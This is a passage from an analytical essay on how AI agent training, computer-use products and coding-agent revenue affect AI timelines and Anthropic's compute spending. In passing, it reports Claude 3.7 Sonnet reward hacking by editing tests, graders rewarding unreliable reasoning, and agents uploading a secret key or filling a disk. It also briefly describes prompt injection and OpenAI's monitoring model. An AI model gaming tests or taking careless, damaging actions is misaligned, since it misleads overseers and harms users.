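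The laboratories have several ways around a shortage. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 environment startups, most with fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers. They report that Anthropic is often a new startup's first customer, and they think the company wants many suppliers so that prices fall. OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, and one founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories had recently brought much more of this work in-house. Losing one supplier would hardly slow the laboratories down. If they lost all of them, the length of the delay would depend on how quickly they could hire the same people.

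### Whether the training carries over

Training on bug fixes brings AGI closer only if the model also gets better at other things, or if fixing bugs speeds up AI research. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested how far the improvement spreads. They took seven public models that other groups had trained on records of agents resolving software issues, and compared each with the model it started from.

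Three of the four tests use Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. In these, a model writes a missing method (a small unit of a program), completes a half-written one, or finds and repairs a broken one. The fourth test, LiveCodeBench, consists of self-contained programming puzzles. The table gives the change in percentage points after training.

| Trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a method | Complete a method | Repair a method | LiveCodeBench |
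|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

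Every model improved greatly on SWE-bench, but scores on the other tests fell in 18 cases and rose in only ten. Most surprisingly, six of the seven models got worse at repairing Django code after training that consisted largely of repairing code. Shibaev and colleagues also trained two models themselves on one Django task at a time. The models improved at whichever task they had practised, but their results on the other tasks fell in 13 of 18 cases.

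Part of this may be an effect of the test, because Shibaev and colleagues made the models answer in a single reply, while the models had learned to work in a loop, reading files and running code. Two of them sometimes ignored the required format, which explains some of the largest drops. Each model had one attempt per problem, so small changes may be chance. The experiment is good evidence that this training didn't make the models better at programming in general, but it doesn't show whether a model trained to fix bugs would also get better at using an agent's tools for other tasks, such as filing expenses.

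It is also unclear how far this applies to frontier models. The seven models are small, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and their developers trained them on a narrow range of tasks. DeepSWE-Preview, whose developers emphasised reinforcement learning, was the only one with more gains than declines. That is compatible with the idea that rewarding a model for success generalises better than training it to imitate records of success, but a single model with a different starting point can't establish this. Shibaev and colleagues accept that frontier models have improved across many kinds of work. Patel and Kourabi give the example of o3 working out where somebody took a photograph, which they say OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do.

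Laboratories also pay for copies of Slack and Excel to train models on. They would have little reason to do this if practice at fixing bugs made a model good at office work, which suggests that skills carry over only in part. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than others. So the effect of agent training on timelines may depend mostly on coding and AI research tasks. Patel and Kourabi point out that much of a laboratory's work is making software run faster on its chips, which a computer can measure and therefore reward. A model could speed up that work even if it were narrow in most respects.

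### How the 2023 predictions turned out

Habryka was right that end-to-end training would make a big difference. Christiano had expected a marginal difference, probably smaller than the one from training on human ratings. DeepSWE-Preview is a small example in which training raised the same starting model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23.0% to 42.2%, a gain of 19 points, which is more than marginal. METR had credited OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 with a 26-point gain, but on different tasks, so the two figures can't show which kind of training matters more. The laboratories' spending also suggests that end-to-end training makes a big difference. Habryka also expected that a company with access to the model would train it and need only a light scaffold, which is consistent with recent models' strong performance in a 100-line loop.

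Christiano was more accurate in predicting a growing gap between a model's immediate answers and what it could do with reasoning and tools, which o1 and o3 confirmed. The gap grew partly because of the training he had expected to add little. He also gave even odds that splitting a task among separate calls would help as much as chain of thought, but that forecast is hard to score. Starace found large gains from structured scaffolds in some settings, METR found none from Claude Code, and Kourabi and Patel describe systems of several cooperating models as promising but much more expensive.

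Christiano had also written, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, that agents might reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking appeared. But in 2025, when no agent could replace a typical office worker, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already reward hacking by editing tests. Christiano was describing agents that were not trained on a score for the whole task. Companies introduced such scores, and the reward hacking he had associated with them followed, so his reasoning about the risk holds up better than his forecast of what developers would do.

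The outcome on readable reasoning is less clear. In the Zürich example, the model writes in plain English that it needs the population and the area and must then divide, as Christiano expected. But a grader that checks only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. Patel and Kourabi suspect that this is why o3 so often made things up. If they are right, this kind of training can make what a model writes a less reliable guide to whether its answer deserves trust, as Habryka worried.

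Christiano's most important error for timelines was to think that knowledge about agents had "at best marginal relevance" to systems trained end to end. Tasks and graders became a training input that laboratories pay for. Sharing ARC Evals' tasks still probably did little harm, since the laboratories could make their own, but it did more than his argument implied.

### The dispute over Mechanize

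Mechanize built a business on this input and set off a public argument. Besiroglu, one of its three founders, had co-founded Epoch AI in 2022 as a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, and the other two, Erdil and Barnett, had worked there. When he announced the new company in 2025, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied, "You are a traitor," Fortune reported. Part of her complaint was that people worried about AI had trusted Epoch's research, and its former staff were now using what they knew to speed up AI development.

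The founders were open about their goal, which Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* describes as systems that can do nearly everything a person does at a computer. The article lists Patrick Collison of Stripe and Jeff Dean of Google among the backers. When asked whether it was ethical to automate all labour, Barnett answered that a much richer society would outweigh the harm of lost jobs. That October, Barnett and colleagues published their essay on the inevitability of automation.

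Critics attacked both the essay's motive and its argument. Kulveit called it an example of clever people finding reasons to see themselves as heroes while doing harm. Drago argued that people can develop some technologies ahead of others, even if they can't stop technology altogether. Keller's criticism, in *Water Above the Ocean*, is harder for Mechanize to dismiss because he largely agrees that technology shapes society. He objected that the essay argues at length that automation is coming but devotes only a paragraph and a half to why the result will be good, and offers no evidence.

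The market for environments supports one claim by Barnett and colleagues, that Mechanize is replaceable. The company competes with dozens of other startups and with its own customers. To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, suppose outside suppliers make AI progress 20% faster for a year, Mechanize accounts for a tenth of that speedup, and rivals would have made up half of its share. Its work would then bring AGI forward by 1% of a year, or between three and four days. If good tasks are as scarce as the interviews suggest, rivals would make up less and the figure would be higher. Several days is a lot for one small company, and the founders say the purpose of their work is to hasten automation.

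The evidence on transfer is less favourable to the essay's claim that technologies arrive in roughly the same order regardless of what people choose. If skills transfer only partly, someone has to decide which tasks to build, and models will first learn the skills those tasks teach. That leaves room for the kind of choice Drago has in mind. At present, though, customers make most of these decisions. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories favour work that is valuable and easy to measure, and expected office work to be the next area to grow.

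## Computer-use products

Much office work is done in programs that a person has to operate by hand. Since October 2024, AI companies have offered agents that operate these programs through the screen, with a virtual mouse and keyboard. The industry calls this computer use.

### Clicking instead of calling

Suppose somebody asks an agent to move a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. If the calendar has an application programming interface (API), a set of commands through which one program controls another, the agent can move the meeting by sending one line with its number and the new date. A computer-use agent instead receives a screenshot, finds the meeting in it and replies with the pixel coordinates to click. The scaffold performs the click, takes a new screenshot and calls the model again. Opening the meeting, changing the date and pressing Save might take half a dozen rounds. Willison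 (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, explains that in Anthropic's first version, the developer had to supply the computer and send the screenshots.

Using an API is much faster than operating software through its screen, as OpenClaw's users in China found, but somebody has to build the connection. Anthropic points out that almost every organisation has old or specialised software without an API. A computer-use agent sees the screen as a series of still images, so it can miss a notification that appears and disappears between screenshots.

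The goal of building AI that can use a computer is older than language agents. In 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform on which AI systems played games and used websites by looking at pixels and controlling a virtual keyboard and mouse. Adept's ACT-1 followed in 2022. Neither became a widely used product. Both lacked a model that could understand a screen, which was one of the obstacles Herd identified when he reviewed his forecast.

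### Three launches in nine months

Anthropic launched computer use with an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. The company had trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the researchers were surprised by how quickly the model learned to use other software, though the post gives no figures. The product was clumsy. While staff were filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording, losing the footage, and in another session it left its task to look at photographs of Yellowstone.

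OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a web-browsing agent for American subscribers on the Pro plan. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it, which combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. In small trials, Operator collected links about bears from Britannica in all ten attempts, but found a Seattle townhouse that met a list of requirements in only three of ten. Its success rate on a search for a concert hall rose from three in ten to eight in ten when the user explained which filters to use.

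On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator with deep research, its tool for writing researched reports, to create ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) says the product could also use a command line and call APIs, so it did not have to click when there was a quicker way. OpenAI planned to close Operator within weeks. Computer use then became a standard function of general models. heise online's *GPT-5.4* describes GPT-5.4 as OpenAI's first general model with computer use built in.

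Anthropic launched its computer-use product three months before OpenAI launched Operator. Three months is a short time to train and launch a product, so OpenAI was probably well advanced when Anthropic announced its own. Google was close too. The Decoder reported when Operator came out that Google's Project Mariner had scored up to 90.5% on WebVoyager, a test of fairly simple tasks on live websites, compared with 87% for OpenAI's model. Without Anthropic's launch, capable computer-use agents would probably have reached the public at almost the same time.

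### Anthropic's case for releasing early

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) says the company released computer use while it was still error-prone to get feedback from developers. *Developing a computer use model* adds that the company thought it safer to introduce the skill early and "begin grappling with any safety issues before the stakes are too high". Anthropic assigns each model an AI Safety Level based on how dangerous it could be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at Level 2, which required no new safeguards, but later models might need Level 3 or 4, and computer use could increase their risks.

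Anthropic's argument resembles the overhang argument, since in both a sudden gain in a strong model is more dangerous than a gradual one that starts with a weak model. But Christiano's trade depends on regaining some time later, while Anthropic's argument works if what engineers learn from the weak model helps them with the strong one, even if no time is regained. Anthropic's argument also doesn't address acceleration, so it can't show that releasing early was good on balance.

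Some evidence suggests Anthropic was right to worry about a late jump in computer-use ability. If training on a calculator and a text editor was enough to get Claude using other software, a company that waited until 2026 could have added the skill to a much stronger model quite quickly. Attackers and safety teams would then have first encountered it at the same time.

Anthropic was also right that the stakes would soon rise. Seven months after the launch, it released Claude Opus 4 under its Level 3 safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI had tested Operator's model and found no added risk of catastrophic misuse compared with GPT-4o, but six months later it treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution. By then, both companies had some experience with weaker computer-use models.

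They used part of that time to work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page for the agent to follow. OpenAI gave Operator a second model that monitored the screen and paused the agent if something looked suspicious, and it later carried Operator's protections over to ChatGPT agent and strengthened them. Anthropic had hoped for this kind of carry-over. Some of the work did not require a public release, though, since OpenAI had already tested Operator against prompt injections internally. In February 2026, 16 months after launching computer use, Anthropic still listed prompt injection as a risk, while reporting that Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it much better than the previous Sonnet.

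### OSWorld from 2024 to 2026

OSWorld is the standard test of computer use. It has 369 tasks, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), and a person typically needs about two minutes for each. Each task starts from a saved copy of a computer's desktop with certain files and programs open, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026). The agent gets an instruction, and when it stops, a script checks whether the result on the computer is right.

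| Model released | Model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% (22.0% with more steps) | Original |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 38.1% | Original |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.0% | Original |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | Verified |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 47.3% | Verified |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | Verified |
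| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Verified |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | Verified |

The developers reported these results themselves. Anthropic showed its Sonnet scores in a chart, and VentureBeat and TechFinitive's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets much better at office jobs* give the numbers for the later models. OpenAI published both GPT scores when it launched GPT-5.4, its first model to pass the human score of 72.4%.

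The series makes progress look smoother than it was. In July 2025 OSWorld's maintainers revised the tasks and grading and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified, so part of the jump between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5 may come from changes to the test. Anthropic and OpenAI both found that allowing more steps also raises scores. Still, the gain from 61.4% to 72.5% in five months was between models of the same family on the same version of the test.

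### OSWorld 2.0 and partial credit

A harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), appeared in June 2026. It has 108 tasks with a median human completion time of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's instructions, match emailed receipts to bank charges, find the employee's details in an earlier report, react to an email that arrives while it is working, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

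The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Its partial-credit score was 54.8%, and people could easily misread that number. A typical task has about 27 checkpoints, and an agent earns a share of the marks for those it satisfies. If $s_i$ is the share earned on task $i$ out of $N$ tasks, the two scores, as *RSIAgent* (2026) writes them out, are

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

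where the last term counts 1 for a perfect task and 0 for any other. An agent that gets nine-tenths of the way through every task scores 90% on the first measure and zero on the second. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly equal partial scores, 49.5% and 48.9%, but Opus 4.7 finished 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. The original OSWorld scores are essentially pass or fail, so nobody should set the 54.8% beside Opus 4.8's 83.5% there. The right comparison is 20.6%.

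Later results on OSWorld 2.0 need checking for other differences. *RSIAgent* uses only 82 of the tasks, taken from a revised August release. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) uses all 108, but supplies a separate tool for running shell commands and uses a different model to simulate the user and do some of the grading.

Success rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. METR had estimated that o3, a much older model, had a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes on METR's own tasks. A long horizon on those tasks evidently doesn't carry over to office work on a screen.

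The agents forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. These errors had replaced inaccurate clicking as the main problem. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes. Some also did damage. One uploaded a project with a secret access key still in it, and another, with 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. Problems like these were supposed to be discovered while models were weak, but developers were still finding them in some of the strongest models of 2026.

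### Scaffold and model

In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a set of computer tasks whose length they could control. One model proposes a small task and carries it out, then does the same with a series of follow-up tasks. Another model summarises the chain as a single instruction. Level 1 contains one small task and takes about five steps, while Level 6 contains six and takes about 45. They tested models with a bare prompt and in Agent S3, a scaffold that adds planning and has the model check its own work.

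| | Level 1 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a bare prompt | roughly 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 in Agent S3 | 36% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 in Agent S3 | 62% | 14% |

On short tasks, the better model added more (26 points) than the scaffold had (about 18). The scaffold's figure is approximate because Xie and colleagues say only that the scaffold roughly doubled the weaker models' success. On long tasks, the scaffold added ten points and the better model added four. When Xie and colleagues regenerated the tasks with three other models, the better model's advantage at Level 6 was always between four and eight points, so that advantage is probably real but small.

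Each level has 50 tasks, so ten percentage points is only five tasks. The grader is a language model, and it accepted 12% of the near misses that Xie and colleagues constructed to fool it. A few wrongly accepted failures would matter a lot at Level 6. People completed 70% of a sample of those tasks.

*OSWorld 2.0* has a smaller comparison of the same kind. Letting the model send several actions at once, instead of waiting for a new screenshot after each, raised Opus 4.7's completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2%. Replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, without that change, raised it to 18.5%. A simple change to the scaffold raised the rate almost as much as the next model release did. On computer use, unlike on SWE-bench, scaffolds could still make a noticeable difference in 2026, so agent builders had some room to get more out of existing models.

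### Use and revenue

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected agents to join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. OpenAI wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use ChatGPT agent. The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the product, reports that the agent peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch. That was 11% of paying users but only 0.6% of the 680 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Within a few months, the agent's weekly users had fallen below one million. The source said people didn't know what to do with a general-purpose agent, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that speed, reliability and security problems contributed to the decline.

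Use of coding agents, by contrast, grew. The Next Web (2026) reports that Codex passed five million weekly users at the end of May 2026 and had roughly eight million by mid-July. These are OpenAI's own unaudited counts and include people who don't pay, so they aren't strictly comparable with ChatGPT agent's four million, but the difference in direction is clear enough.

The cost of finishing a task may explain part of it. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0 and completed 20.6% of tasks, so each finished task cost about $350. For GPT-5.5, the figure was about $196. A person paid $50 an hour would do the median task for $80, and the customer wouldn't have to identify the four in five attempts that failed. By contrast, tests can automatically catch many failed bug fixes.

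OpenAI also halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from selling agents, to $1.4 billion. Even if all of that had come from computer use and gone to computing power, it would have paid for about 7% of the $19 billion in research computing projected for 2026. The true share must be far smaller, because the forecast includes other agents and most people who tried ChatGPT agent were already paying for ChatGPT. Unless they bought extra credits, their use took up chips without adding revenue.

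Computer use may have had more effect as a part of other products. Laboratories buy simulated websites to train models on, and Replit, one of Anthropic's first customers for the skill, used it to test apps while its coding agent was building them. Sales figures for computer-use products would not include that contribution. Coding ability also helps with computer-use tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, APIs and files, although the benchmark was designed around the screen. Companies that were improving their models at coding were therefore also improving them at much of this office work, and would have done so even if nobody had launched Operator.

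## Claude Code and other coding products: revenue and demand for compute

Coding agents brought in much more revenue than computer-use products. Anthropic made Claude Code, its coding agent, generally available in May 2025 and said the product's run-rate revenue had reached $1 billion by that November. In February 2026, Anthropic said the figure was over $2.5 billion, out of $14 billion for the whole company.

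Whether sales on this scale shorten timelines depends on how much of the money goes to chips used to develop new models, and on whether AI developers would have had those chips anyway.

### How much of the revenue comes from agents

Anthropic's total revenue has grown very fast since February. Willison (2026) collected the company's announcements up to May. The July figure comes from one unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The last two figures come from Anthropic's disclosures, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

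| Date | Anthropic's run-rate revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion |
| 6 April 2026 | over $30 billion |
| May 2026 | over $47 billion |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | about $71 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion |

Anthropic's accounts support the run-rate of $47 billion, which one good month could have inflated. That run-rate implies about $11.8 billion a quarter, and Anthropic recorded $11.6 billion in revenue from April to June. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, made the accounts public in October 2026.

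Claude Code made up about 18% of the February total. If it kept that share, its annualized revenue was about $14.5 billion by the end of October. Agents as a whole must account for more, because many customers run Claude inside agents that they or other companies built. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of the growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and do office work.

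Office work probably contributes the smaller part. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each person who uses Anthropic's business product for work other than coding (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). About 250 customers spend at least $10 million a year. A company would need more than 11,000 users at $75 a month to spend that much, so most of the largest bills must come from programmers and automated systems. Agents' share of revenue therefore lies between Claude Code's 18% and the 80% that businesses pay by usage.

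Smaller companies raised money on coding agents too. Cognition, which makes Devin, raised more than $400 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $10.2 billion. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, raised $2.3 billion that November at a valuation of $29.3 billion, by which time its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. OpenAI's Codex had roughly eight million weekly users by July 2026. Adding up all these companies' revenues would count some money twice, because Anysphere buys much of its AI from the laboratories. If a programmer pays $20 for Cursor and Anysphere spends $12 of it on Claude, Anysphere and Anthropic report $32 of revenue between them, although the programmer spent only $20.

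No single one of these products was essential. If Claude Code had never existed, a good part of its revenue would probably have gone to other AI developers. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI had launched its own agent, Codex, by May. Customers also seem willing to switch. Anthropic's revenue grew by only 45% in the third quarter of 2026, after 147% in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company struggled against OpenAI and others in those months, partly because people disliked several of its models, though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip.

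Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises another possibility, that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation. The run-rate's 14% rise in October is evidence against this. At that pace it would grow by about 48% over a quarter, so growth had at least not slowed further.

### Agents' share of tokens

Revenue figures don't distinguish agents from chatbots, but token counts might. *State of AI* (2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz covering 100 trillion tokens, found that programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late 2025. In 2026 agents passed humans in token use on the service, according to the xskill article about OpenRouter.

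Tokens are a poor measure of computing power, however, because the scaffold sends the model the whole conversation again at every call. If an agent makes $n$ calls and each adds $m$ tokens to the conversation, the number of tokens the model reads is

$$m(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

With 50 calls that add 2,000 tokens each, the model reads 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. AI companies avoid most of the repeated work by caching, or storing, the results of processing the earlier text. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price to read cached tokens, so the 2.45 million repeated tokens cost as much as 245,000 new ones. The whole task costs as much as 345,000 new tokens, less than a seventh of what it would cost without caching.

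Suppose agents and people each use half of a service's tokens, and only the agents' tokens are cached like this. Agents would then account for about 12% of the cost of reading tokens. The true figure is probably higher, because long chats also use caching and agents write a lot of text, which costs more per token than reading it. But even if agents have passed humans in tokens, people could still be using most of the chips.

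OpenRouter handles roughly 1% of the world's AI use, and that share isn't typical. Most ChatGPT users and most Claude Code subscribers never go through it. Its data is good evidence that agent use grew quickly among developers who shop around for models. Anthropic's revenue is a better guide to the share of worldwide demand that comes from agents, though it still leaves a wide range of possible values.

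### From sales to investors' money

Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in February 2026, one of the largest private funding rounds in the technology industry, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). On 28 May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised another $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation. The two rounds together are about 35 times what Cursor and Cognition raised in late 2025, so almost all the investment relevant to frontier training went to the laboratories.

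Revenue growth seems to have driven the rise in Anthropic's valuation from February to May. Investors paid about 27 times run-rate revenue in February and about 21 times in May, so revenue grew more than enough to explain the higher valuation. The relationship weakened after May. By the time Anthropic set a price range for its shares in November, its run-rate revenue had risen another 72%, but it was seeking a valuation of about $1 trillion, hardly more than in May and about 12 times run-rate revenue.

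Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, and that Google has committed up to $40 billion. Part of this money returns to the two companies when Anthropic pays them for computing power, but the investment still gives Anthropic chips that it could not have paid for from revenue at the time.

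Anthropic had spent hardly any of its funding on chips by the time of the filing. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. Unspent money doesn't provide compute for training, but it helps a company sign very large contracts because suppliers can see that it is able to pay.

### The shortage and the contracts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had planned for revenue and use to grow tenfold a year, but that in the first quarter of 2026 they grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold. This means they roughly tripled during the quarter, since tripling every three months produces 81-fold growth in a year. That fits the rise in Anthropic's revenue run-rate from $9 billion to over $30 billion by early April. At the planned rate, revenue and use would have grown by a factor of 1.8, so Anthropic finished the quarter with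 about 70% more demand than it had planned for.

Anthropic could not quickly buy enough computing power to meet demand. It buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It can rent extra capacity at short notice, but usually at a higher price. By October it was also having trouble getting enough from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly regarded it as a competitor, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026).

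Anthropic's answer was to sign contracts on a scale that few companies ever have. The largest named suppliers in the filing are these:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161 billion | five-year leases | no, except on default |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | only if Google breaches the contract |
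| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | only if Microsoft breaches the contract or fails to deliver |

On 6 April 2026, Anthropic announced an expanded partnership with Google and Broadcom that covers several gigawatts of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom's help. Some of the capacity leased from Broadcom came online in 2026, and more will follow from 2027. An order this large, placed years ahead, gives manufacturers a reason to build more chips than they otherwise would.

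The SpaceX deals met a more immediate need. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) dates them from May to October 2026. They include the rental of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300 megawatts of power and about 220,000 GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. Colossus 1 was already running, so Anthropic got chips much sooner than it would have from a new building, but the rental added nothing to the world's supply. SpaceX also develops the Grok models and can't train them on the chips it rents to Anthropic.

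When Anthropic raised $65 billion that May, it said it would use part of the money to expand its computing capacity to meet growing demand. The company runs its computing power as a single pool for every kind of work, so capacity it contracts for to serve programmers can also be used for training at night, or for the whole of the following year.

These contracts can also outlast the demand that led to them. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of infrastructure deals, about 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. In June 2026 its customers were committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, as Kahn reports, while Anthropic's own minimum purchase commitments were about $266 billion. If customers left, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips that had served them, and the obvious use for those chips, for as long as its cash lasted, would be training.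 A collapse in demand for agents would therefore not immediately undo the effect of agents on training, and might briefly increase it.

### What was committed before agents earned much

Much of the AI industry's spending came too early for coding agents to have paid for it. In January and February 2025, before the preview of Claude Code, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta announced plans for about $320 billion of capital spending in a year, much of it on AI data centres. Claude Code's annualised revenue that November was $1 billion, about 0.3% of that amount.

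The revenue came too late to have caused the spending on data centres, but the hope of revenue could have contributed. Altman was then predicting that agents would join the workforce within the year, and people who approved data centres may have believed something similar. Crediting agents with that spending requires showing that the prospect of agents persuaded these people, and that better chatbots, search and advertising would not have been reason enough.

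According to its accounts, Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, and it spent far more on computing power in those years. In the first half of 2026 its computing bill was $8.95 billion, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier. But if it bought that capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, it made most of the arrangements between the middle of 2024 and the middle of 2025, when Claude Code was either not yet on sale or only just released. Investors paid for that growth in computing based on their expectations.

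Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments nearly quintupled in the first half of 2026, from about $55 billion, roughly in step with its run-rate revenue. It has since signed another $245 billion or so, including leases. By November its total commitments, including leases, had reached $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It is hard to believe that Anthropic would have committed to so much in these later contracts, or that suppliers would have let it, if revenue had stayed near its 2025 level.

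The contracts don't clearly make Anthropic's computing power grow faster than before. About $70.7 billion of the commitments fall due in the 12 months from 30 September 2026. That is just under four times the annual rate of computing costs in the first half of 2026, and almost the same growth as in the year before, when agent revenue could not have paid for it. The comparison is inexact because the $70.7 billion is a minimum, so the real increase may be larger, and payments due don't exactly match accounting costs. On these figures, agent revenue has so far let Anthropic sustain a growth rate it had already reached with investors' money. That is still a large effect if growth would otherwise have stopped, and investors who could provide a few billion dollars a year to a company with little revenue might well have refused to provide $70 billion.

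### Customers and researchers share the same chips

Tom's Hardware estimates from the filing that the share of Anthropic's compute that went to research rose in the year when the company ran short of computing power. That share should have fallen if demand from agents had crowded out research.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
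| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Paying customers' share of computing, at most | 44% | 27% |

Revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving customers only slightly more than doubled. Part of this gap is due to efficiency, and the rest probably reflects the chip shortage, which limited how many requests Anthropic could serve. Although customers wanted more, Anthropic still put at least 66% of its computing spending into research and its own use of Claude. Over the whole period, the split shifted towards research, though half-yearly totals could hide a few weeks in spring when Anthropic moved chips from training to customers. The company doesn't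 publish how it decides on the split.

Serving customers set back Anthropic's research computing by three months at most. If Anthropic had turned away every user, paying or not, and kept the same chips, its research would have had about 50% more computing power. Research spending was growing nearly fivefold a year, and at that rate it takes about three months to grow by half. The realistic delay is shorter, because chatbot users take some of the capacity and a company with no customers would have had trouble financing the chips.

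The research figure includes a third use of chips, Anthropic's own use of Claude. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that this use grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Since April, its value at customer prices has exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding stock compensation. Customer prices overstate the cost, because Anthropic spends only about 15 cents to serve a dollar's worth of Claude. But agents working for Anthropic's own engineers still take chips from training. The next section discusses whether they speed up research by more than the loss of those chips slows it.

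### A year's agent revenue, converted into research

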